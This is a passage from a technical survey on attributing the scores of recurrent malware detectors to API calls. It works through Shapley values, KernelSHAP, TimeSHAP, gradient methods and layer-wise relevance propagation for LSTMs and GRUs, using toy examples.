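Let $N$ be the set of $T$ calls in a trace, and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the calls in the subset $S$ are present. The subset is called a coalition, and $v$ is called the value function. Computing $v(S)$ requires a removal rule, as LIME does. The marginal contribution of call $i$ to a coalition $S$ that doesn't contain it is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

In the toy classifier, *a* contributes 0.10 when *b* is absent and 0.60 when *b* is present. Leave-one-out gives only the 0.60, and adding *a* to the empty trace gives only the 0.10. The Shapley value averages over both situations. The calculation starts with an empty trace, restores the calls one at a time, and credits each call with the resulting change in the score. A call's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

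| Order of restoring | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* | Credit to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |

Each row's steps lead from 0.10 to 0.90, so every row adds up to 0.80, and so do the averages. In each order, the joint effect of 0.50 goes to whichever of *a* and *b* is restored later, so each gets half of it on average. The order in which calls are restored doesn't change their order in the trace, because each call goes back to its original position.

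Many orders put the same calls ahead of $i$. If $S$ contains those calls, there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange them and $(T-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the calls that follow $i$. Grouping the orders in this way gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If either *a* or *b* alone were enough to bring the score to 0.90, SHAP would give each 0.40, whereas leave-one-out gives each zero and LIME gave each 0.267. SHAP also gives more credit than LIME to calls in patterns that need many calls. When ten calls must all be present to raise a score from 0 to 1, each gets a Shapley value of 0.10, compared with about 0.045 from the formula Mardaoui and Garreau derived for LIME.

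### The axioms

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of requirements. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states four of them:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gain, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two calls that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a call that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. For a detector that averages the scores of two networks, SHAP therefore gives the average of their attributions.

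In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME and three based on Shapley values, share one form, and they named their own version SHAP. They replaced symmetry and linearity with "consistency", which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Consistency in this sense does not mean that explanations will agree across runs or retrained models.

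Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only one of fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, a symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods compared. This suggests that SHAP's way of sharing credit is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to any particular network.

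Linearity is the hardest requirement to justify intuitively. Kumar et al. (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that it suits models that add up separate effects better than models that depend on combinations of features. Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one has a far larger value than the others.

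### Why a long trace needs an approximation

The formula uses every coalition of calls, and a trace of 1,000 calls has $2^{1000}$ of them, or about $10^{301}$, which is too many for any computer to run the network on.

Shortcuts avoid the enumeration for some simpler models, but one is unlikely to exist for recurrent networks. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) covers recurrent classifiers with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute exact SHAP values for all such networks in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One of the proofs uses the efficiency axiom. If removed symbols are replaced at random, the attributions add up to the classifier's output minus its average over all sequences of the same length. Anyone who could compute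 the attributions exactly could therefore find out whether the network ever returns "malicious" for a sequence of that length, which is already an NP-hard problem.

LSTMs and GRUs use gates instead of ReLU units, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Exact computation is feasible for weighted automata, a simpler kind of sequence model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) notes that researchers have proposed these automata as stand-ins for neural networks. But the SHAP values would then explain the automaton, so they are useful to an analyst only if it behaves like the detector.

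### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is LIME with different weights. A mask $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of the $T$ calls gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{T-1}{\binom{T}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(T-|z'|)}.$$

With this weight and no penalty on the coefficients, a regression on all the masks gives exactly the Shapley values. The formula gives the full and the empty trace infinite weight, so the linear model has to match the classifier's output on both.

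The toy classifier shows this in one line. With three calls, the six masks between empty and full all have a weight of 1/3. The constant must be 0.10, and the coefficients must add up to 0.80. Substituting the second condition into the squared errors leaves

$$(\phi_a-0.10)^2+(\phi_a-0.60)^2+(\phi_b-0.20)^2+(\phi_b-0.70)^2+2\phi_c^2,$$

which is smallest at $\phi_a = 0.35$, $\phi_b = 0.45$ and $\phi_c = 0$.

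For a long trace, KernelSHAP gives much of its weight to masks that keep or remove only a few calls. With 1,000 calls, the masks that remove a single call have about 250 times the total weight of those that remove exactly half. Masks that keep or remove at most ten calls have 39% of all the weight. Half of that 39% goes to masks that keep at most ten calls and replace the other 990 or more. The resulting traces are the inputs least like anything in the training data, so the removal rule may strongly affect the result.

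Like LIME, KernelSHAP gives different results from run to run. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it reached similar accuracy with fewer evaluations than sampling the Shapley formula directly. Neither tree had more than 100 input features, and a trace can easily have 1,000 positions.

### Gradients and DeepLIFT

If the network's weights are accessible, its gradients can take the place of most of the altered traces. Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline input $x'$, moves from one to the other in a straight line, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

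$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Expected gradients averages this quantity over many baselines from a background dataset. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026), a study of climate and energy models, applied it to an LSTM, using 200 background windows and 400 random samples per explained window. The study attributed the output only to the continuous inputs and kept the categorical ones fixed. Every token in an API-call trace is categorical, so the method must take gradients with respect to the embeddings, and a call's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its $d$ embedding entries.

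Integrated gradients depends partly on how the network behaves at points between the embeddings of two calls, even though those points represent no call. Suppose a version of the toy classifier accepts values between 0 (absent) and 1 (present) and computes $0.10 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.50ab$. Integrated gradients then gives 0.35 to *a* and 0.45 to *b*, the same as the Shapley values. If the last term is changed to $0.50a^3b$, the score stays the same for every trace that can occur, but integrated gradients gives 0.475 to *a* and 0.325 to *b*, which reverses the ranking. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore treats integrated gradients as a different extension of Shapley's idea to continuous inputs.

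DeepLIFT also compares an input with a reference, but works backwards through the network in a single pass. For each component it computes a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input. For a tanh unit whose input moves from $u'$ to $u$, the multiplier is $(\tanh u - \tanh u')/(u-u')$. Multiplying these along each path and adding up the paths gives attributions that sum to the difference between the input's score and the reference's. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP computes the multipliers from the Shapley values of the individual components. This only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network, because chaining the components treats the network as linear.

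Lundberg and Lee list linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with one input as components with Shapley values that are quick to compute. An LSTM or GRU also multiplies gates by content. For the product $gc$ of a gate $g$ and content $c$, with reference values $g'$ and $c'$, the gate's Shapley value is $(g-g')(c+c')/2$. Software may use another rule and produce different attributions.

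### TimeSHAP: grouping the older events

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks that score a stream of events. Applied naively to such a network, KernelSHAP alters only the latest event and leaves the hidden state unchanged, so earlier events get no credit. TimeSHAP can remove any event in the sequence by replacing all of its features with their averages in the training data, then running the network from the beginning. KernelSHAP doesn't miss earlier calls when a detector receives the complete trace as one input, because it can treat every position as a player. TimeSHAP's averages are also an awkward replacement for API calls, because no call has the average embedding.

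The more useful contribution for long traces is pruning. TimeSHAP first looks for a point before which the events hardly matter:

1. Split the sequence after event $i$, beginning with $i = l-1$, where $l$ is the number of events. The older block contains events 1 to $i$ and the newer block the rest.
2. Treat the two blocks as the only players and compute the older block's Shapley value exactly, which takes four coalitions:
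$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all})-v(\text{new})\bigr].$$
3. If $|w_{\text{old}}|$ is below a tolerance $\eta$, stop. Otherwise move the split one event further back and repeat.
4. Run KernelSHAP with the older block as a single player and every newer event as a player of its own.

The search runs the network only a few times per event, and each event it moves into the older block halves the number of coalitions in the last step.

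Bento and colleagues tested the method on a GRU that detects bank account takeovers from logins, transactions and changes to account settings. They explained 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged and sampled up to 32,000 coalitions for each. That is enough to compute exact values only for sequences of about 15 events or fewer.

| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
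|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of players | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Largest number of players | 2,187 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation over 10 runs | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Without pruning, the standard deviation of the attributions between runs was 1.71 times their mean. At $\eta = 0.025$, the setting that Bento and colleagues chose, the standard deviation was still about as large as the mean.

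The latest event received 41% of the score on average, but in one sequence of 286 events it received almost nothing. Most of the credit there went to the events just before it, including a change of account settings followed by a login and transactions, a pattern that fraud analysts know well. The analysts' agreement shows that the explanation was plausible. Two other findings are better evidence of faithfulness. The explanations gave the client's age a high attribution, and a later audit found that false alarms were more frequent for older clients. Two features received zero attribution throughout, and both turned out to be constant in the data.

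According to *C-SHAP for time series* (2025), TimeSHAP assumes that recurrent networks mainly use the later part of a sequence. If an early call matters, the older block keeps a large value until the split has passed that call, so pruning saves little computation. The largest number of players in the table barely falls between $\eta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.025$, which suggests that this happened with some sequences. It might happen often with a bidirectional LSTM, because the backward half reads the earliest calls last. Cancellation is more dangerous, because it can hide calls that matter. If one old call raises the score by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.30, the block's value can be close to zero, and TimeSHAP would show neither effect.

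Later methods group events throughout the sequence. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of segmenting time series and found that the number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) builds its players from groups of related variables and stretches of time. Grouping reduces the computation but leaves open what the network should receive in place of an absent group. According to *GRAIL* (2026), related methods with grouped players still replace absent parts with an average, which creates unrealistic inputs.

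### Interventional and conditional value functions

A Shapley value is unique only once $v$ is fixed, and there are several ways to fix it. The simplest uses one baseline, such as a trace of padding tokens. Warnecke and colleagues, for example, ran SHAP with zeros in place of the removed entries. Two other versions draw the replacements from data. If $x_S$ stands for the calls that remain and $\bar S$ for the positions of the removed ones, they are

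$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The interventional function $v_{\text{int}}$ fills the gaps with calls from randomly chosen traces, even if they do not fit the calls that remain. The conditional function $v_{\text{cond}}$ averages only over traces that contain the remaining calls at the same positions. The two functions are equal if the positions are statistically independent.

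Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, then assumed that features are independent to make it computable. KernelSHAP therefore normally computes interventional values, as Marzouk and colleagues note.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this supposed approximation is the right definition. Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns only the first. The features could record whether a program calls `CreateToolhelp32Snapshot` and `Process32FirstW`, if programs always made both calls or neither. For a program that makes both, the score is 1, while the average score is 0.50. Interventional SHAP gives the whole difference of 0.50 to the snapshot call. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each call, because seeing either one reveals the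 other.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function. Under $v_{\text{cond}}$, the feature changes the value of a coalition, so it isn't a dummy, even though the network doesn't use it.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate, especially for long traces. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are usually unknown and have to be approximated. Averaging over matching examples in the training data works badly, because few traces match once several calls are known. If ten calls were equally common at every position and independent of each other, five known positions would leave about one match among 100,000 traces. Once only the explained trace is left, restoring further calls doesn't change the average, however much the network relies on them. Sundararajan and Najmi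 describe the extreme case, in which every feature value in an input is unique in the data and all the features get equal attributions, whatever the model does.

### The case against SHAP in malware detection

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) apply these objections to detectors that read static features of Windows programs, such as byte frequencies, strings and section headers. They prove four results, one about interventional SHAP and three about conditional SHAP.

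Interventional SHAP combines features from different files. If groups of features depend on each other in real files, these combinations are distributed differently from real data, so the attributions partly reflect how the detector behaves on files that could not exist.

Conditional SHAP dilutes credit among redundant features. Suppose each of $m$ features reveals all the others and the detector reads only one of them. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between this file's score and the average score. Once any one of the features is known, the detector's output is known too, so every non-empty coalition has the same value. Only the feature that comes first in an order changes the value, and it changes it by $\Delta$. Each feature comes first in a fraction $1/m$ of the orders, so

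$$\phi_j = \frac{\Delta}{m}\qquad\text{for every } j = 1,\dots,m.$$

Four redundant features that share a difference of 0.80 therefore get 0.20 each, even though the detector uses only one of them. Interventional SHAP would give that feature 0.80 and the others zero.

The redundancy needn't be exact for an unused feature to get credit. If the score depends only on feature $B$, through a function $g(B)$, and the other feature $R$ has the value $r$, then conditional SHAP gives $R$

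$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

The sign of this number depends on the data. Suppose a detector ignores delays, its average score is 0.50, and its average score for programs that delay is 0.70. A delay then gets an attribution of +0.10. In a collection where many harmless installers delay, the average for delaying programs might be 0.40, with the overall average still at 0.50. The same delay in the same program would then get −0.05, even though the detector has not changed.

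The experiments used LightGBM and XGBoost, two kinds of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Mohseni and colleagues found clear dependence between groups of features in three datasets, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. For example, byte frequencies, byte entropy and strings were correlated in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. Such dependence is the condition under which the four effects can arise, but finding it doesn't show how large they are, and the experiments did not demonstrate a change of sign.

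Mohseni and colleagues tested the effect of redundancy directly on EMBER-2018 by adding exact copies of features and measuring how much attribution the originals lost. Their LightGBM and XGBoost detectors both had an AUC of 0.990 (1 would mean that they rank every malicious file above every benign one). With one copy each of 20 features, the originals' total attribution under LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% that the formula predicts for $m = 2$. As they added up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others briefly gaining.

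The match at 49.5% is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. If 100 copies of the same feature shared its credit, the original would lose 99%, but the losses under LightGBM levelled off between 40% and 50%. Mohseni and colleagues explain that LightGBM's trees split on only a few of the copies. A tree can split on a copy only if the copy was there during training, so they appear to have retrained the detectors, although they describe them as fixed. If so, the new detectors use some of the copies and a faithful explanation should give those copies credit, whereas the theorem is about copies that a detector ignores. They also don't say which version of SHAP they ran, so the experiment cannot show that conditional values caused the shift.

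### Repeated and dependent calls in a trace

The four proofs hold for any classifier that meets their conditions, including an LSTM. The percentages come from boosted trees on static features, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages for API-call traces.

API-call traces almost certainly meet the condition for unrealistic combinations. A write needs a handle from an earlier call, and filling gaps from another program's trace will often separate the two. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) similarly criticizes Shapley methods for ignoring the correlations between adjacent events in business event logs, which also consist of ordered, dependent steps. Experiments are needed to determine how much these mixed traces distort an LSTM's scores.

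Exact redundancy is rarer. One `NtDelayExecution` in a trace doesn't determine where the other 299 are, so the $1/m$ formula for conditional SHAP doesn't apply directly to repeated calls. But each repeated call can still get little credit, even with a single baseline. If the network's score depends only on whether a delay occurs anywhere, and rises by 0.80 when one does, each of 300 delays gets 0.0027 by symmetry. The attributions of all the delays add up to 0.80.

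Adding up the shares of repeated calls does not always repair the ranking. Suppose the toy program writes to the registry twice and the classifier needs only one of the writes. Kumar and colleagues analysed the case where a copy of one feature joins two others, and the same arithmetic applies here. *a* comes before both writes in a third of the orders, so it gets $\tfrac13(0.10)+\tfrac23(0.60)=0.433$. Each write gets $\tfrac13(0.20)+\tfrac16(0.70)=0.183$, or 0.367 for the two together. The second write therefore moves *a* above *b*, even after the writes' shares are added up, although the classifier's score is the same. Treating each type of call as one feature restores 0.35 for *a* and 0.45 for *b*, but loses the calls' positions.

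The second write adds nothing to the score of the full trace, yet it still gets a positive attribution. *MinShap* (2026) proves that this can happen in general and concludes that Shapley values are a poor guide for selecting a small set of features. But a recurrent network's score may depend on how often a call is repeated, in which case the second write matters and should get credit. To find out, researchers would have to remove repeated calls from real traces, one at a time and together, and run the trained network on the results.

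*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) addresses redundancy by dropping symmetry and averaging only over orders that place known causes before their effects. In a trace, the call that opens a file would always come before the write that uses its handle. The scores then depend heavily on which orders are permitted. If *a* must come before *b* in the original toy trace, *a* gets 0.10 and *b* gets 0.70. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

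### The reply: SHAP answers the question it is given

Mohseni and colleagues do not claim that SHAP miscalculates. Its values satisfy the axioms once the players, the value function and the background data are fixed. Defenders of SHAP can therefore say that the two value functions are for different questions, and that a conditional value is wrong only when it is used to answer an interventional question.

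In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their average values. Following the rankings from interventional SHAP reduced the predicted risk far more than following those from conditional SHAP, which had given credit to features the model didn't use. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here conditional SHAP found more of the 40, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and conditional SHAP spread the credit to the rest.

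By the same reasoning, an analyst who suspects that a detector has learned a sandbox artefact needs interventional values, because the analyst wants to know what the detector uses. Conditional values could suit a researcher who wants to know which calls tend to accompany a malware family. Either kind of attribution can be interpreted only if its assumptions are known, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

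Even when the value function is stated, a Shapley value may not show whether a feature is relevant to a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one gets zero. In that work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A Shapley value instead measures the average change over all coalitions, most of which are far from the trace that the program produced. The second registry write has a value of 0.183, but deleting it leaves the score at 0.90. An analyst can check whether the alarm depends on that write by deleting it and running the classifier once more.

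## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the score back through an LSTM or GRU

LIME and KernelSHAP run the network on hundreds or thousands of altered traces, many of which no program could produce. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs it once, on the original trace, then works backwards from the score, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it until every call has a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. LSTMs and GRUs multiply signals by gates, and the rule for dividing credit between signal and gate largely determines which calls receive it.

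### Conservation and the epsilon rule

The relevance of a number inside the network is its share of the score. If number $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and passes the part $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to number $i$ in the layer below, conservation requires

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Every layer then has the same total, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the whole score, whereas SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. LRP normally divides the raw score $s$, which is about 3.48 when the probability $p$ is 0.97.

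For a malware-family classifier, the calculation can start from one family's output alone or from the difference between two families' outputs. The difference would show, for example, which calls favoured Emotet over Qakbot. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used such differences to explain why a language model scored a singular verb higher than a plural one.

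A linear layer computes $u_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ij} + b_j$ from its inputs $y_i$. The epsilon rule gives each input a share in proportion to its term in the sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{y_i w_{ij}}{u_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)}\,R_j.$$

The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose the final layer of a detector returns $s = 2.00$, of which 1.30 comes from the first entry of the hidden state, 0.50 from the second and 0.20 from the bias $b$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the two entries receive relevances of 1.30 and 0.50. The bias receives 0.20, which is not passed back any further because the bias does not depend on any API call.

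The attributions therefore add up to less than the score here, and with a negative bias they would add up to more. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) assign the bias's share of the relevance to the bias itself by default. They also describe a version that divides that share equally among the layer's inputs, which restores the total but gives relevance even to inputs that contributed nothing.

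An activation function such as $\tanh$ has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance on unchanged.

LRP removes no calls, but it has an implicit baseline of zero. Under the epsilon rule, an input of zero gets no relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, an input's relevance equals the fall in the score when that input is set to zero. In this respect, LRP resembles the removal rule that replaces embeddings with zeros.

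### The product of a gate and a signal

The epsilon rule works by comparing the separate terms of a sum, which a product doesn't have. If a gate of 0.8 multiplies a signal of 0.25, the result is 0.20, and setting either factor to zero would make the result zero.

Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017 to give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that a gate only controls how much information passes through. The gate's value still affects the result, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the sum it belongs to.

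Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, added a mathematical argument for favouring the signal over the gate. They looked for the nearest point where the product is zero and asked which factor must change to reach it. A logistic gate never reaches zero, so only the signal has to change. The argument is exact if the signal comes from a linear or ReLU unit, but only approximate for the $\tanh$ of a standard LSTM. It does not favour the signal if both factors come from a logistic function.

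Other researchers, working on machine translation and reinforcement learning, divided the relevance between the gate and the signal. The table compares four rules on two products, one with relevance 0.40 and one with relevance −1.20.

| Rule | Gate 0.8, signal 0.25 | Gate 0.8, signal −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | gate 0, signal 0.40 | gate 0, signal −1.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 each | −0.60 each |
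| In proportion to the values | gate 0.305, signal 0.095 | gate −19.2, signal 18.0 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | gate 0.305, signal 0.095 | gate −0.619, signal −0.581 |

The proportional rule divides by the sum of gate and signal, although the network never adds them. When the signal is negative, that sum can be close to zero, which makes the shares enormous. The 2019 chapter needed a stabiliser of 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tested all four rules on LSTMs and found that giving all the relevance to the signal was far more accurate than sharing it with the gate in any way.

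### One LSTM step, backwards

With this rule, the backward pass through an LSTM uses the same equations as the forward pass, in reverse order. All products and divisions below are entry by entry.

1. The hidden state $h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$ passes all its relevance to the memory cell $c_t$. The output gate gets none. The cell adds this amount to any relevance it has already received from step $t+1$.
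2. The cell, $c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, divides its relevance between the new content and the old:
$$R(g_t) = \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)} \odot R(c_t), \qquad R(c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)} \odot R(c_t).$$
3. The candidate content, $g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$, passes its relevance through $\tanh$ unchanged. The epsilon rule then divides it among the embedding $x_t$, the earlier hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the bias $b_g$.
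4. The calculation moves to step $t-1$ and repeats.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) notes that the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ receives relevance by two routes, directly through the forget gate and again through $h_{t-1}$.

Take the hidden-state entry with relevance 1.30 from the example above. It passes all of this to its memory cell. If the forget gate is 0.9, the old content 0.5, the input gate 0.8 and the new content 0.25, the cell's value is

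$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.$$

The old content accounts for 0.45 of the 0.65, so the earlier cell receives $1.30 \times 0.45/0.65 = 0.90$. The new content receives the remaining 0.40. If the current call supplies 60% of the sum inside $\tanh$, the earlier hidden state 30% and the bias 10%, the call gets 0.24, the hidden state gets 0.12 and 0.04 stays in the bias. The 0.90 and the 0.12 continue back to earlier calls.

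Along the direct route, a call's share of the cell shrinks with every later forget gate, so early calls in a long trace can receive almost no relevance. This is the right result if the network no longer holds information about them. But relevance reaches the call only through the matrix $W_g$. The other three matrices applied to the same embedding, $W_i$, $W_f$ and $W_o$, affect the result only through the gate values.

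### One GRU step, backwards

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe the same rule in another way, treating gates as weights that change from step to step. For a GRU, the backward pass starts with the hidden state, $h_t = (1-z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, because there is no separate memory cell:

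$$R(\tilde{h}_t) = \frac{z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t}{h_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h_t)} \odot R(h_t).$$

The old state $h_{t-1}$ gets its share of the relevance in the same way, with $(1-z_t) \odot h_{t-1}$ in the numerator. If the update gate is 0.2, the old state is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.25, the new state is $0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45$. A relevance of 0.90 then splits into 0.80 for the old state and 0.10 for the candidate.

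The candidate's share passes back through $\tanh$ and is split among $x_t$, the product $r_t \odot h_{t-1}$ and the bias. The reset gate $r_t$ receives no relevance, so the product's whole share goes to $h_{t-1}$, in addition to the share $h_{t-1}$ receives directly. The update gate $z_t$ also receives no relevance.

PyTorch's GRU applies the reset gate after multiplying by $U_h$, so this share passes back through the gate first and then through $U_h$. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) analyses a GRU that also applies the reset gate after $U_h$, and describes giving all the relevance to the signal as a widely adopted strategy.

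### One number per call

The backward pass leaves a relevance for each of the $d$ entries of a call's embedding. Adding them gives the attribution of the call:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=1}^{d} R(x_{t,k}).$$

In a bidirectional network, relevance reaches each embedding from both directions, and the sum includes both. The sum can also cover only part of the embedding. With the hashed features that Zhang and colleagues used, an analyst could add up the relevance for a call's name and for its arguments separately to see which mattered more.

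The same call can receive different relevance in different contexts. Arras and colleagues showed this for words in 2017, using a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes. When they explained the class "very negative", the word "n't" usually received negative relevance before a negative word such as "waste" and positive relevance before a positive word such as "funny". Squared gradients, the method they used for comparison, are never negative, so they could not show this difference. The model classified only 46.3% of the sentences correctly, so these examples illustrate the method but don't prove it accurate.

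### When contributions nearly cancel

Suppose the new content in the LSTM example is −0.5 instead of 0.25. The cell's value falls to $0.45 - 0.40 = 0.05$. If the cell still received a relevance of 1.30, the old content would get 11.70 and the new content −10.40, both far larger in magnitude than the score.

A cell with a small value would usually receive less relevance, because it contributes little to the score. In the original example, the cell received two units of relevance for each unit of its value. At the same rate, a cell with a value of 0.05 receives 0.10, which splits into 0.90 and −0.80. This split is reasonable, since two calls may have pushed the score in opposite directions. But the total of 0.10 would hide both effects, as the value of a block can in TimeSHAP.

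A larger stabiliser absorbs more relevance, which shrinks both shares. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it absorbs about 2% of the 0.10. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the shares shrink to 0.18 and −0.16, so 80% of the 0.10 is not assigned to any call.

Cancellation is a bigger problem for rules that send relevance into the gates. When the terms inside $\tanh$ cancel, the signal and its relevance are both close to zero, but when the terms inside a logistic function cancel, the gate is close to 0.5 and can still receive a lot of relevance. Suppose an input gate of 0.505 has relevance 0.20, and the input to its logistic function is 0.02, the sum of 0.52 from the current call and −0.50 from the earlier state. The epsilon rule would give the call 5.20 and the earlier state −5.00. This may be one reason why the sharing rules did badly on standard LSTMs.

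### Calls that act through a gate

Giving gates no relevance avoids those extremes, but it can hide a call whose only role is to open or close a gate. Suppose a network computes the toy classifier's score as

$$0.10 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.50\,ab,$$

where $a$ stands for the delay and $b$ for the registry write, as before. If the delay works as a gate in the last term and the write as the signal, the write gets the whole 0.50. The delay's relevance is then 0.10 and the write's is 0.70. If the network reverses their roles, the delay gets 0.60 and the write 0.20. The classifier's score is the same for every trace, so the difference comes entirely from how the network computes it. Equal sharing would give 0.35 and 0.45, the same as SHAP.

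An LSTM could easily learn the first arrangement. Its hidden state would record that the program has waited, which would open the input gate when the registry write arrived. If the delay had no other effect, LRP would give it zero relevance, even though the write would look harmless without the delay. Leave-one-out can check for this. If removing a call with almost no relevance changes the score considerably, the call may be acting through a gate.

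The evidence for the rule has little bearing on calls that only open a gate. Arras, Osman and colleagues trained their LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. The usual version of this task uses separate markers to show which numbers count, but the team left them out because nobody could say how much relevance a marker should receive. It is equally unclear how much relevance a call that only opens a gate should receive.

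Changing the network can reduce the problem. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes an LSTM whose gates receive earlier outputs but not the current input. This network also fixes its forget gate at 1 and adds only positive values to the cell, so contributions cannot cancel or fade with time. But an earlier call can still open a gate for a later one without getting any relevance for it. Removing all the gates prevents this, but the network then loses its main way of responding to combinations of calls. Either change requires training a new detector, so neither can explain one already in use.

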